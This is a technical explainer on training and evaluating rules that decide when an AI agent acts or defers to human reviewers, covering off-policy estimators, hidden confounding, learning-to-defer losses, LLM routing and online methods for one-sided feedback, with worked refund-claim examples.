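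Standard estimators still produce a number. Let q(x) be the logging probability of the option that the new rule would choose, and let μ(x) be that option's average outcome. Where q(x) is zero, inverse propensity weighting has no cases to count, so it leaves out their whole contribution:

bias = −E[μ(x) · 1{q(x) = 0}].

For the refund agent, this is −0.2 × 0.60 = −0.12, so the estimate is 76% instead of 88%. The method in effect counts every odd case as a failure. Scoring a success as 0 and a failure as −1 changes the estimate to 96%.

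The self-normalised estimator gives 95%, because it averages over the simple cases alone. A doubly robust estimator fills the gap with its prediction model, and no observed outcome can correct that prediction. Its bias is

E[(μ̂(x) − μ(x)) · 1{q(x) = 0}],

if the known probabilities are right everywhere else. A model that has seen only simple cases might predict 95% for odd ones too, which would put the estimate 7 points too high. So the same log can produce 76%, 95% or 96%, depending on a choice that an analyst may hardly notice making. Checking for zero logging probabilities before running any of these estimators is essential.

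### Reporting the range or staying close to the old rule

The most cautious response is to report the range itself. Acting on simple cases and deferring odd ones has a value of 93%, so switching to a rule that executes everything could gain at most 3 points and lose as many as 17. That is a good reason not to switch without further evidence, though it doesn't prove that switching would be wrong. Switching would be better only if the agent succeeded on more than 85% of odd cases, and a specialist may know whether that is realistic.

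Alternatively, the operator can consider only rules that stay within the evidence. If the company has handled simple cases both ways but always deferred odd ones, it can change how it treats simple cases and must keep deferring the rest. It can then estimate the value of every rule under consideration, provided there is no hidden confounding. (Training methods can apply a softer version of this restriction, or optimise the worst case directly.)

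Staying close to the old rule preserves any mistake in how it handled the cases it always deferred. This does no harm while the agent would succeed on only 60% of odd cases, because deferring them is the best choice anyway. Suppose a new version of the agent would succeed on 95% of them. Executing everything would then be worth 95%, and by still deferring the odd cases the company would lose an average of 2 points per case received, with no sign of the loss in the log. Agents improve quickly, so a restriction that was sensible for one version may be harmful a few months later.

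### Treating consistent expert decisions as labels

A more ambitious response is to fill in the missing outcomes with human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that in selective-label problems, overlap often fails because experts found the cases easy. For example, doctors never test some patients because they are sure the result would be negative. The missing result then reflects the doctors' knowledge, which a model could learn.

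Their procedure first trains a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because every case has one. Where the predicted chance of a decision that reveals the outcome is below a small cutoff, such as 5%, the procedure uses the human decision as the missing label. For other cases, the outcome model learns from observed outcomes, and inverse propensity weighting can correct the remaining imbalance.

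They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. On the real data, the added labels made little difference to overall performance because few calls were almost certain to be screened out. The labels helped much more in a partly artificial version of the data with many more such calls. In that version, however, the workers' confident decisions were correct by definition, so the result shows that a model can learn what experts know, but it does not show whether the experts were right.

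One person's habit can look like a consensus if that person handles all the cases of some kind. At the hotline, different shifts receive different calls, and each call has only one worker's decision. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address this by estimating how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They accept a case as consistent only if the prediction doesn't depend on one or a few people.

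They then tested the method in simulations based on emergency patients, with 20 invented experts. Every patient had a recorded outcome, so the main test concerned a related problem. The outcome, hospital admission, missed some patients who needed priority. Using the experts' consistent decisions as labels raised the AUROC for identifying patients who needed priority from 0.796 to about 0.86, even when the experts were often wrong about other patients.

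Shared errors are more dangerous. The next table shows what happened when the researchers made some or all of the experts biased against women.

| Simulated bias | AUROC, recorded outcomes only | AUROC, with experts' consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
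| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method withstood a bias that only some experts held or that had exceptions. When every expert made the same error every time, it treated the error as knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from decision records alone whether a consensus is correct or mistaken. They suggest checking whether the added labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the last simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the others. A shift that large deserves investigation, but the check would miss a shared error unrelated to the groups being compared.

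In the real hotline data, the method found more of the cases in which a social worker later confirmed the report or offered the family services, and it did not get worse at predicting which children would be removed from their homes. This is evidence that call workers know things the usual training label leaves out. But the researchers could score only calls that workers had chosen to investigate, so we can learn little from the result about the calls that everyone screened out, which are the ones with no overlap.

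Consistent decisions can also come from a rule that has nothing to do with prediction. All judges detain defendants who are ineligible for bail because the law requires it, so their agreement is not evidence that any particular defendant would have missed a court date. Software makes this problem worse, because a fixed threshold that defers every unusual refund is perfectly consistent, but its 200 deferrals all come from one rule rather than from independent judgements.

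A doctor who doesn't order a test is predicting its result, whereas a reviewer who keeps a refund claim may only think that a person would handle it better, so a deferral doesn't mean the agent would have failed. If the company labelled every deferred odd case as a failure for the agent, it would estimate a 76% success rate for executing everything, the bottom of the possible range, even though the agent would succeed on 60% of those cases. Consistent decisions are safer to use as labels for what reviewers would do. If reviewers have refused a certain kind of claim 98% of the time, a model can predict the next refusal fairly well, and the company may be able to save the reviewer's time. That doesn't show the refusals were right, and if the reviewers share a mistake, the model will repeat it.

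## Training a deferral rule from past decisions

Reweighting and bounds can score an existing deferral rule. Training searches a huge number of rules for the one with the best score, and often changes the agent as well. The search needs a value for both deferring and not deferring in every case. Errors in these values do more harm in training than in evaluating a single rule, because the search often selects a rule whose score is too high by luck.

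### The standard loss and its missing terms

Let f(x), h(x) and y again be the model's answer, the human's and the correct one. Mozannar and Sontag start from the error rate of the model and human together:

L(f, π) = E[1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{π(x) = act} + 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{π(x) = defer}]

An error count changes in jumps, so a neural network can't learn from it by small adjustments. They therefore replace it with a smooth loss. The network gives a score to each possible answer and one more to deferring, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If s_y is the share of the correct answer and s_defer the share of deferring, the loss on one case is

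−log s_y − 1{h(x) = y} · log s_defer.

Suppose that among claims that look alike, paying is right for 60%, refusing is right for 40%, and the reviewer is right on 90%. The average loss is lowest when the shares for paying, refusing and deferring are in the proportions 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.9, or about 32%, 21% and 47%. Deferring has the largest share, so the rule defers. This is the right choice because the reviewer is right more often than a rule that always pays or always refuses these claims.

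This result assumes a network flexible enough to represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that neither the loss nor its later extensions to several experts have a guarantee for more limited models. Even if the available models include a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule, minimising the loss may not find it.

An operator needs the correct answer y to compute either part of the loss, and also needs the human's answer to compute the deferral part. The log of a working deferral system lacks the human's answer for every case the agent handled. Leaving out the deferral part for those cases amounts to assuming that the human would have been wrong. In the refund log, reviewers saw 5% of simple cases and got 97% of those right, so they would appear to be right on only 4.9% of simple cases, compared with 81% of odd cases. The trained rule would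 then defer the odd cases mainly because the old rule deferred them.

Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 labelled photographs but not for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when people make mistakes, then applied it to the larger set. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images, versus 95.1% for a system that compared separate estimates of the classifier's and the human's confidence. However, the 5,000 photographs were a random sample, unlike the cases that a deferral system sends to people.

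### Learning from one analyst per case

Fraud departments usually have several analysts, and each alert goes to only one of them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that trains a single model for the whole team. Given a case and an analyst's identity, the model predicts whether that analyst would decide correctly. Each logged decision provides one training example, and patterns in colleagues' decisions improve the predictions for analysts who have made few. A separate classifier estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right. A solver then divides each batch of alerts between the classifier and the analysts, within each person's daily limit.

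DeCCaF was tested on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts. In one scenario, a false alarm cost about a seventeenth as much as a missed fraud. The average cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.63 for a method with a separate model of each analyst, and 3.40 for DeCCaF. DeCCaF was significantly better than the separate models in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. Its model of the analysts had an AUROC below 0.5 in that scenario, so the model was no use for telling good decisions from bad ones.

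The simulation also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. It assigned past alerts to analysts at random, so the model didn't have to correct for some analysts getting harder cases than others. It also supplied the true label for every application, including those a real bank would have declined. DeCCaF therefore deals with missing human predictions but not with missing outcomes.

### Learning from rewards when there is no correct answer

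Often the log contains only the action someone took and what came of it. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, train from such logs with a method called LCP-HAI. Let aᵢ be the logged action on case i, rᵢ its reward and C(xᵢ) the cost of a review. Let d(x) be the probability that the new rule defers, and let f(a|x) and h(a|x) be the probabilities that the agent and the humans choose action a. Training maximises

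Σ [ d(xᵢ) · (rᵢ − C(xᵢ)) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) · f(aᵢ|xᵢ)/h(aᵢ|xᵢ) · rᵢ ].

Humans made every decision in the log, so for a deferred case the formula can use the logged reward, minus the cost of review, without reweighting. For a case the agent would decide, the formula uses inverse propensity weighting, with h(a|x) estimated from the log.

Suppose reviewers refused 75 of 100 similar claims and paid 25. Refusing earned 0.6 on average and paying earned 0.9, so the reviewers averaged 0.675, or 0.625 after a review cost of 0.05. Giving each paid claim a weight of 4 yields an estimated value of 25 × 4 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.90 for an agent that always pays. The rule would let this agent act, although nobody has ever run the agent. That is the right choice if the 25 paid claims were typical, but possibly a bad mistake if the reviewers chose them using information missing from the log.

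### Training the agent and the rule together

Gao and colleagues compare two ways of maximising this objective. Two-stage training first fits the agent to the whole log, then freezes the agent and fits the deferral rule. Joint training fits both at the same time, so the agent doesn't need to perform well on cases that humans will handle.

This matters when the agent can't be good at everything. In an extreme example, an agent is so simple that it must offer every customer the same remedy. Of 100 complaints, 60 are about damaged goods and need a replacement, and 40 are about late deliveries and need a refund. Reviewers correctly decide all of the damaged-goods complaints but only half of the late-delivery ones.

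With two-stage training, the agent learns to send replacements, because that is right for 60 of the 100 complaints. The rule then defers the 40 late deliveries to the reviewers, who get 20 of them right. The company therefore handles 80 complaints correctly, for a value of 78 after deducting for the reviews. With joint training, the agent learns to give refunds and the reviewers handle the damaged goods. All 100 complaints are then handled correctly, for a value of 97 after the deduction.

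Alves and colleagues object that joint training makes the system dependent on its reviewers. If all the reviewers were away for a day, the jointly trained agent would get 40 complaints right and the other agent would get 60 right. Joint training is therefore riskier for a company whose review team varies in size.

Gao and colleagues used five people's judgements about passages from biomedical articles in their main test with real human answers. They turned the judgements into a log by revealing the reward only for the label a person had chosen. The table gives the total reward on about 300 test passages.

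| Cost per review | Humans alone | Agent alone | Two-stage training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.30 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

At every review cost, joint training roughly matched or beat the better of humans alone and the agent alone. The clearest gain was at a cost of 0.10. At 0.05, it scored 2.2 points higher than humans alone, well within the margin of error. Its reward also rose when the review cost increased, which can't happen with a perfectly trained rule, so differences of two or three points mean little.

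Strangely, the trained two-stage rule scored 231.5 when reviews were free, less than the 250.3 it would have scored by deferring every case. A weak agent can't explain this, because the rule could have ignored the agent and deferred every case. One possible cause is that the agent had been trained to maximise its estimated reward on the same log, which would make the estimate too high and deferral look worse by comparison. The two methods were closer on other data, and did about equally well on the photographs of CIFAR-10H.

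The method can also fail badly where humans always made the same choice. In a simulation with 10,000 test cases, humans always took the same, correct action on half of them. Humans scored 1,239 on their own, and the jointly trained system scored −1,008. Assuming that the action nobody took was the worse one raised the system's score to 2,417, but the simulation was designed so that this assumption held.

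### When an agent made the logged decisions

The LCP-HAI objective uses the logged reward as the value of deferring, which is valid only if humans made all the logged decisions. In a log that mixes human and agent decisions, some of the rewards come from the agent's decisions. If the agent handled nearly all cases of some kind, deferring on them would appear to be worth the agent's reward minus the cost of a review, so it would never seem worthwhile.

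The correction is to weight each case by who decided it. Let e(x) be the probability that the old system deferred a case, and b(a|x) the probability that the old agent chose action a. The objective becomes

Σ [ d(xᵢ) · 1{human decided}/e(xᵢ) · (rᵢ − C(xᵢ)) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) · 1{agent decided}/(1 − e(xᵢ)) · f(aᵢ|xᵢ)/b(aᵢ|xᵢ) · rᵢ ].

If the company keeps its agent and retrains only the deferral rule, f and b are the same and their ratio drops out. On the refund log, the formula then gives the true values, which are 0.85 for deferring odd cases, 0.60 for acting on them, 0.92 for deferring simple cases and 0.95 for acting on them. Gao and colleagues use a similar weight to choose among several people, dividing by the probability that the case would be assigned to the person who decided it in the log. At a review cost of 0.05, choosing among individuals raised the reward on the biomedical passages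 from 237.5 to 257.3, and the system never consulted the least accurate of the five people.

A log in which an agent made every decision is harder to use, because it contains no human results at all. The company could ask reviewers what they would do on a sample of cases, estimate h(a|x) from their answers, and value deferral at

h(aᵢ|xᵢ)/b(aᵢ|xᵢ) · rᵢ − C(xᵢ).

This method requires human decisions but not their consequences, so the data it needs is fairly easy to collect. But it ignores anything the reviewers know that isn't in the log. Suppose half of the claims of a certain type are honest, and a reviewer can tell which ones by calling the customer. The reviewer pays half the claims and is always right. The formula uses only how often the reviewer pays, so it estimates a success rate of 50%, the same as for someone tossing a coin. By contrast, the rewards recorded in a log of human decisions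 already include the value of the call.

### Why rarely tried choices look too good

Suppose 1,000 odd claims fall into 50 narrow kinds with 20 claims each, and the company let the agent handle two randomly chosen claims of each kind. The agent succeeds on 60% of every kind, while reviewers are worth the equivalent of an 85% success rate after subtracting their cost, so the company should defer every claim to reviewers. But in about 18 of the 50 kinds (36%), the agent will succeed on both claims by chance, and its estimated success rate will be 100%.

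A learner that always takes the higher estimate will give those 18 kinds to the agent. The estimated value will be 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.85 = 90.4%, but the actual value will be 0.36 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.85 = 76%. Rarely tried choices have the noisiest estimates, so they produce most of the estimates that are too high by chance. Estimates for the agent that are too low by chance do no harm, because the learner leaves those kinds with the reviewers.

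Swaminathan and Joachims correct for this by subtracting a penalty for noise, an approach they call counterfactual risk minimisation. In terms of value, training maximises

V̂(π) − λ · √(V̂ar(π)/n),

where V̂ar(π) is the variance of the weighted outcomes under the new rule and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the rule that looks best has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for deferring everything. With λ = 2, their scores are 78.8% and 82.3%, and the learner correctly defers everything. With λ = 1, the penalty would be too small and the learner would still choose the worse rule.

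The penalty also depends on rescaling the losses as described earlier. Without the rescaling, a rule that disagrees with every logged decision could have an estimated loss of zero with no variance, and would look perfect.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the penalty on four labelling tasks, using logs they generated from a weak model. It reduced the average number of wrong labels on every task, from 2.81 to 2.20 per document in the best case and from 0.921 to 0.918 in the worst. A model trained on complete labels averaged only 1.19 and 0.22 on the same two tasks, so the penalty removed only some of the errors caused by the incomplete log. The penalty also doesn't correct for hidden confounding, because it shrinks as the log grows but the bias from confounding doesn't.

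### Four ways to defer under hidden confounding

If past reviewers knew things the log doesn't record, a learner's estimates for the agent may be wrong, and what the reviewers know may be a reason to keep using the reviewers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, compare three earlier methods with their own, causal-target-based learning to defer (CTLD), so their descriptions of the earlier methods come from competitors. All four methods assume a limit Λ on how strongly the hidden information could have affected past choices.

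In the main example, a doctor can withhold or give a treatment, and higher outcomes are better. Allowing for hidden information, the average outcome for a certain type of patient is between 5 and 15 without the treatment and between 8 and 18 with it.

Jesson and colleagues (2021) estimate a range for the effect of the treatment and have the system defer if the range contains zero. Here the effect could be from 8 − 15 = −7 to 18 − 5 = 13, so the system defers. The rule is easy to explain, but it defers even when the possible harm is tiny and the possible benefit is large.

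Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) give each option a cost and train a classifier to choose the one with the lowest cost. According to Li and colleagues, the cost of deferring depends on the outcome of the individual patient in the log. If the doctor gave the treatment and the outcome was 17, the cost is 5 − 17 = −12. If the outcome was 9, it is 5 − 9 = −4. Li and colleagues consider this training signal too noisy. But the noise averages out over many similar patients, leaving the doctor's average result, which is what a deferral rule needs. The criticism is stronger for small datasets.

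Gao and Yin (2025) treat the weights as uncertain. For an action that doctors chose 10% of the time, the ordinary weight is 10, but with Λ = 2 it could be from 5.5 to 19. Their method chooses the rule that performs best under the least favourable weights in the allowed range. Li and colleagues say that such weights can make the results unstable.

CTLD constructs its training target from the outcome ranges themselves, in three steps.

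1. It estimates the highest and lowest average outcome of each action that Λ allows. If doctors chose the action half the time and Λ = 2, the upper limit counts the best third of recorded outcomes 1.5 times and the rest 0.75 times. The lower limit does the same with the worst third.
2. It divides the overlap of the two ranges by their combined span. In the example, they overlap from 8 to 15 and together span 5 to 18, so the target for deferring is 7/13, or 0.54.
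3. It compares the midpoints, 10 and 13, and scales the difference by the combined span. This gives targets of 0.39 for withholding the treatment and 0.61 for giving it.

A neural network learns to predict these three numbers from the patient's description, and the system chooses the option with the largest. Here the largest is 0.61, so the system gives the treatment, even though more than half of the combined range overlaps. The targets for the two actions always add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5, and a network that matched its targets would defer only when the overlap exceeded the larger one.

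In simulations, CTLD had lower regret than nearly all the other trained methods and was less sensitive to a wrong choice of Λ. On partly simulated data from a programme for infants, its average outcomes were among the highest, and it deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's method.

These results are good, but the target leaves out how much a reviewer would help. Suppose both actions have an average outcome between 10 and 10.1. The ranges overlap completely, so the target for deferring is 1. Yet the doctor's recorded average must also lie between 10 and 10.1, so a review could improve the average outcome by at most 0.1. CTLD has no penalty for review that would stop it from deferring such cases. Its theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out this problem, because it measures regret against the best rule according to the same target.

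### Will future reviewers decide as past ones did?

Li and colleagues follow Ghoummaid and Shalit in assuming that the expert who receives deferred cases is the one who made the logged decisions. They value a rule at

V(π) = E[1{π(x) ≠ defer} · Y(π(x)) + 1{π(x) = defer} · Y(A)],

where A is the action in the log. Deferring a case is therefore worth whatever happened last time. LCP-HAI relies on the same assumption when it uses the logged reward for deferred cases.

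Deferral can change how well the same people decide. A doctor who used to examine every patient may now receive only a file, and lose the impressions from the examination that made their judgement valuable. Reviewers will also see a different mix of cases. In the galaxy experiment of Pesenti and colleagues, a change in the mix lowered people's recognition of smooth galaxies by 10 percentage points. Alves and colleagues note that a system may send its best analyst the hardest cases, which could lower that person's measured accuracy and hurt their performance reviews.

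This matters more when deferring helps less. For odd refund cases, the reviewers' success rate could fall from 90% to 65% before deferring stopped being worthwhile. Where deferring gains only 5 points, a drop as large as the one in the galaxy experiment would make it the worse choice. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would measure their current performance on a fair sample and provide new training data.

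### Routing between language models

A language model is a more predictable reviewer than a person, at least until its developer updates it. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) trains a router that sends each prompt to one of several models, using a log that contains only the chosen model's result. The value of a result is its accuracy minus its cost, with the cost weighted by how much the user cares about price.

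Tsiourvas and colleagues first make a doubly robust estimate of what every model would have achieved on every prompt. They then train the router to minimise estimated regret directly, so that training concentrates on mistakes that lead to a worse choice. Many systems would instead train a model to predict the estimated values and pick the option with the highest prediction. The table shows average values for a benchmark of 44,241 prompts and 13 language models.

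| How the router learned | Cost weight 0 | Cost weight 300 | Cost weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From every model's result on every prompt | 85.99 | 72.16 | 58.83 |
| Separate predictions of accuracy and cost, ignoring selection | 66.88 | 59.15 | 38.97 |
| One prediction of value for each language model | 83.34 | 68.59 | 54.33 |
| Predictions from similar prompts | 84.52 | 67.82 | 56.99 |
| Predictions of the doubly robust estimates | 83.54 | 68.95 | 54.56 |
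| Direct minimisation of estimated regret | 84.97 | 70.47 | 56.95 |

The researchers take the poor results in the second row as evidence that routers must correct for how the old system chose models. But the method in the third row, as they describe it, uses no weights and still closes most of the gap. The last two rows provide a cleaner comparison because both methods start from the same doubly robust estimates. Training directly on regret added 1.4 to 2.4 points at these cost weights. At the highest cost weight, it matched predictions from similar prompts.

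The researchers constructed the logs artificially, in a way that violated one of the method's assumptions. For each prompt, a model that would answer correctly was about 2.7 times as likely to appear in the log as one that would answer wrongly. The choice of model therefore depended on the outcome in a way that the prompt alone may not explain, which is a form of hidden confounding. The router still came within a few points of one trained on complete data, so the method tolerated at least this much confounding.

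The figure of 70.47 was also the same to two decimal places in all ten runs, although each run used a new log and trained a new router. The router most likely sent every prompt to the same language model. If so, always using that model was better than any of the other routers trained on partial logs at that price. Before paying to maintain a trained deferral rule, a company should therefore compare it with the best fixed choice, such as always acting or always deferring.

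## Learning during deployment from one-sided feedback

Unlike a rule trained on a fixed log of past decisions, a rule that keeps learning after deployment affects its own training data, because each decision to act or defer also determines whether a new label arrives. An early mistake can therefore prevent the collection of the labels that would correct it. Which mistakes persist depends on whether acting or deferring reveals the outcome.

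| What reveals the result | What learning costs | Estimate that can stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only acting, as in lending | Failed actions | The agent's success rate, too low |
| Only deferring, when nobody checks executed cases | Reviews the agent didn't need | The agent's success rate, too high |
| Each path, but only its own payoff | Failed actions and unneeded reviews | The value of either path, too low |

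Theorists study one-sided feedback under the name apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a learner sees apples one at a time and finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Discarding a good apple and tasting a rotten one both count as mistakes. Tasting can stand for acting, as when a lender approves a loan, or for deferring, as when a card company investigates a payment for fraud. In the fraud example, which comes from *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), letting the payment through gives no immediate sign of whether it was fraudulent.

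### Five correct reviews in a row

Suppose we learn whether the agent was right only when it defers, and reviewers never err. An error adds a loss of 1 and a review adds a loss of 0.2, so acting is better than deferring only if the agent is right more than 80% of the time. At some confidence level, the agent is right 70% of the time. The best rule defers every case at that level, because acting adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 more loss per case, on average, than deferring.

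A naive learner reviews five cases, then acts whenever the agent's average so far is above 80%. If the agent is right 70% of the time, it gets all five right with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. The average is then 100%, so the learner stops deferring and gets no more labels that could lower it. Over 10,000 such cases, the resulting loss is equivalent to about 1,000 errors. The average can also first exceed 80% after a later review. The chance that it does so at some point from the fifth review onwards is about 54%.

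Bad luck does less harm than good luck when deferring reveals the label. If an agent that is right 90% of the time failed two of its first five reviews, its average of 60% would keep it deferring, and further reviews would gradually raise the average. When only acting reveals the label, bad luck is the greater danger, because after a poor start the agent stops acting and gets no more labels.

### Acting only on a lower bound

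KL-PBD, an algorithm that Saketos and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the average with a pessimistic estimate. For each confidence level, let N be the number of completed reviews and ĥ the share in which the agent was right. The estimate is the lowest accuracy q that satisfies

N · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

Here T is the horizon, the total number of cases the system will receive, and

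kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))

measures how poorly an accuracy of q fits the observed share. With immediate reviews, the system acts only when this lower bound reaches the break-even accuracy, 80% in the example.

If the agent has passed every review, kl(1, q) is simply ln(1/q). For a horizon of 10,000, the right-hand side is 11.43, so after five correct reviews the lower bound is only 10% and the system keeps deferring. The bound reaches 80% when

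N ≥ 11.43 / ln(1/0.8) = 51.2,

which means 52 correct reviews in a row. An agent with 70% accuracy would manage that about nine times in a billion attempts.

This caution leads to unnecessary reviews when the agent is good. The table shows roughly how many reviews a good agent would need if its observed share matched its true accuracy, and how much worse this would be than letting it act from the start.

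| True accuracy | Reviews before acting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 122 | 18 |
| 90% | 312 | 31 |
| 85% | 1,364 | 68 |
| 82% | 8,909 | 178 |
| 81% | More than 10,000 | 100 |

When the accuracy is closer to break-even, it takes longer to tell which side it is on, but each wrong choice loses less. The total loss is therefore largest at an intermediate distance, here about two percentage points. For K confidence levels, Saketos and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than K log T/γ if every accuracy is at least γ from break-even. For any accuracies, it grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

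In one experiment with immediate reviews, a small language model answered each medical exam question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. This confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since the model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. After 50,000 questions, regret averaged 113 for KL-PBD and 2,584 for a learner that used plain averages. A system that treated the agreement share as the true accuracy had a regret of 2,511.

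Results for plain averages also depended heavily on chance. On mathematics problems, with slower reviewers and a different model, that learner's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs. Runs with fewer deferrals had higher regret, as we would expect from a self-confirming error. On the same problems, using the agreement share unchanged beat KL-PBD, with a regret of 102 after 100,000 questions compared with 299. The agreement share was nearly accurate there, and a good initial estimate can beat learning from scratch for a long time.

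With immediate reviews, once KL-PBD starts acting at a confidence level, it never reviews cases at that level again. This is safe only if accuracy stays constant, as the theory assumes. If an update made the agent worse, there would be no new labels to reveal the decline, so the operator would have to restart the learning or keep some random audits. The variant KL-PBD+ replaces the right-hand side of the inequality with ln(O/N), where O is the number of cases that have arrived at that level. In the 80% example, an agent that passed its first five reviews would then act without review until the lower bound fell below 80%, which would happen by the 16th case and trigger another review. On the medical questions, this variant reduced regret from 113 to 42.

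An operator has the feedback KL-PBD needs if each question has a correct answer and reviewers reliably supply it. Reviewer errors distort the estimate. If the agent and the reviewer are each right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions and err independently, they agree on only 82%, so the agent would appear barely worth using.

Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling, which is less cautious. For each case, the system draws one plausible value of the unknown quantity at random from its current beliefs, then makes the best choice for that value. If all accuracies were equally plausible at the start of the example, five correct reviews would leave a 26% probability (0.8⁶) that the accuracy was below 80%. The system would then review 26% of the next cases, whereas the naive learner would review none and KL-PBD all of them. For a model with d features, Grant and Leslie prove that regret, averaged over the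 starting beliefs, grows no faster than √(dT log T). They tested the method on simulated data.

### Trading mistakes for reviews

Regret adds errors and reviews together, which requires a weight for each. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) counts them separately. Its classifier can answer or abstain, and receives the true label only if it abstains. The paper compares this classifier with the rule that abstains least often among those on a fixed list that make no mistakes.

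The basic algorithm keeps every rule that has not yet made a mistake on a labelled case. When the remaining rules all agree, it follows them. When they disagree, it abstains with probability p and otherwise gives an answer that at least one of them recommends. A bad rule typically makes about 1/p mistakes before an abstention exposes one. Setting p = T^(−μ) therefore gives about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions over T cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 cases, that means 100 of each if μ is 1/2, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 excess abstentions if μ is 1/4.

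No algorithm can escape this trade-off, because the number of reviews multiplied by the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to T, the number of cases. Suppose a learner reviews 100 cases of a type that the agent seems to handle perfectly. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the reviews find no mistakes. The agent would then make about 100 mistakes over 10,000 cases. With only ten reviews, an error rate of 10% could go unnoticed about as easily, and the agent would make about 1,000 mistakes.

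These rates describe how the numbers grow but don't give the totals an operator should expect. Gangrade and colleagues used a list of 600 rules in their experiments. For a list of that size, 10,000 independent cases and p = 1%, their bound allows more than 100,000 mistakes, which exceeds the number of cases and guarantees nothing. All 600 rules also made mistakes, so the researchers discarded a rule only when its observed errors exceeded a tolerance. With that change, the learner's results on photographs and gas-sensor readings were close to the best possible in hindsight. A deployed agent could use the method if every deferral produced a reliable label, but its operator could rarely be sure that a perfect rule was on the list.

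Some operators have a fixed limit on errors instead. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers a hospital that can either test a patient or predict whether the patient is ill. Its algorithm, SCOUT, keeps the running error rate below a limit α at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. SCOUT needs about √T more tests than a simple threshold rule set by someone who already knew the patient mix and the true risks.

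SCOUT fits a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of symptoms into a probability of illness. It tests patients whose sum is close to zero, where the probability is close to 50%. It widens this range to allow for errors in its estimates, and at first the range includes everybody. With an error limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula requires testing at least the first 4,500 or so patients. In simulations, the error rate began far below the limit and rose towards it without exceeding it.

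The error limit applies to all patients, including those whom the hospital tests and therefore cannot misclassify. An agent that deferred 80% of its cases could be wrong on a quarter of the cases it executed and still meet a 5% limit. An operator who cares about the executed cases would need a limit on those alone, which SCOUT doesn't set. The guarantee also depends on the logistic model being correct, and the simulations met that condition by design.

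### Taking risks to learn

When only acting reveals the label, a rare failure is easier to find than a rare success. Suppose refund claims come in countless types and the agent handles all but one correctly. It can act on everything, fail once on the exception, and defer that type from then on. Now suppose the agent can handle only one type, and which one is unknown. Trying each new type would cause repeated failures, but deferring everything would miss every success. Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes in this second situation grows like √T. If every claim revealed its label, one mistake would be enough to identify the type the agent can handle.

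How much risk is worthwhile? Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the best policy for cases that all look alike. A success earns 1 − c, a failure loses c, and rejecting a case earns nothing. If the operator knew the success rate, acting would therefore pay whenever it was above c. Let p̂ be the estimated success rate and n the number of results behind it, including any built into the starting beliefs. Each case counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. The best achievable value is

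V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[p̂ · V(n+1, p̂₊) + (1 − p̂) · V(n+1, p̂₋)], 0 },

where p̂₊ and p̂₋ are the new estimates after a success and a failure. The part in square brackets is the expected value of continuing with one more result. It is never negative, so acting can be worthwhile even when p̂ is below c. Wei proves that the estimate needed for acting starts low and rises towards c as results accumulate.

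For example, let c be 0.8 and γ be 0.99, and suppose all success rates are equally plausible at the start. The first action has a 50% chance of success, so its expected payoff is −0.3. One simple plan is to stop at the first failure, but to continue permanently if the first five actions all succeed. The expected payoff from the five-action trial is −0.38. All five actions succeed with probability 1/6, and including that probability, the expected payoff from later actions is 0.91. The plan is therefore worth about 0.53, so rejecting the first case would be a mistake.

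When evidence is scarce, both KL-PBD and Wei's policy make the system more likely to choose the option that reveals the label, which is deferring in KL-PBD and acting in Wei's policy.

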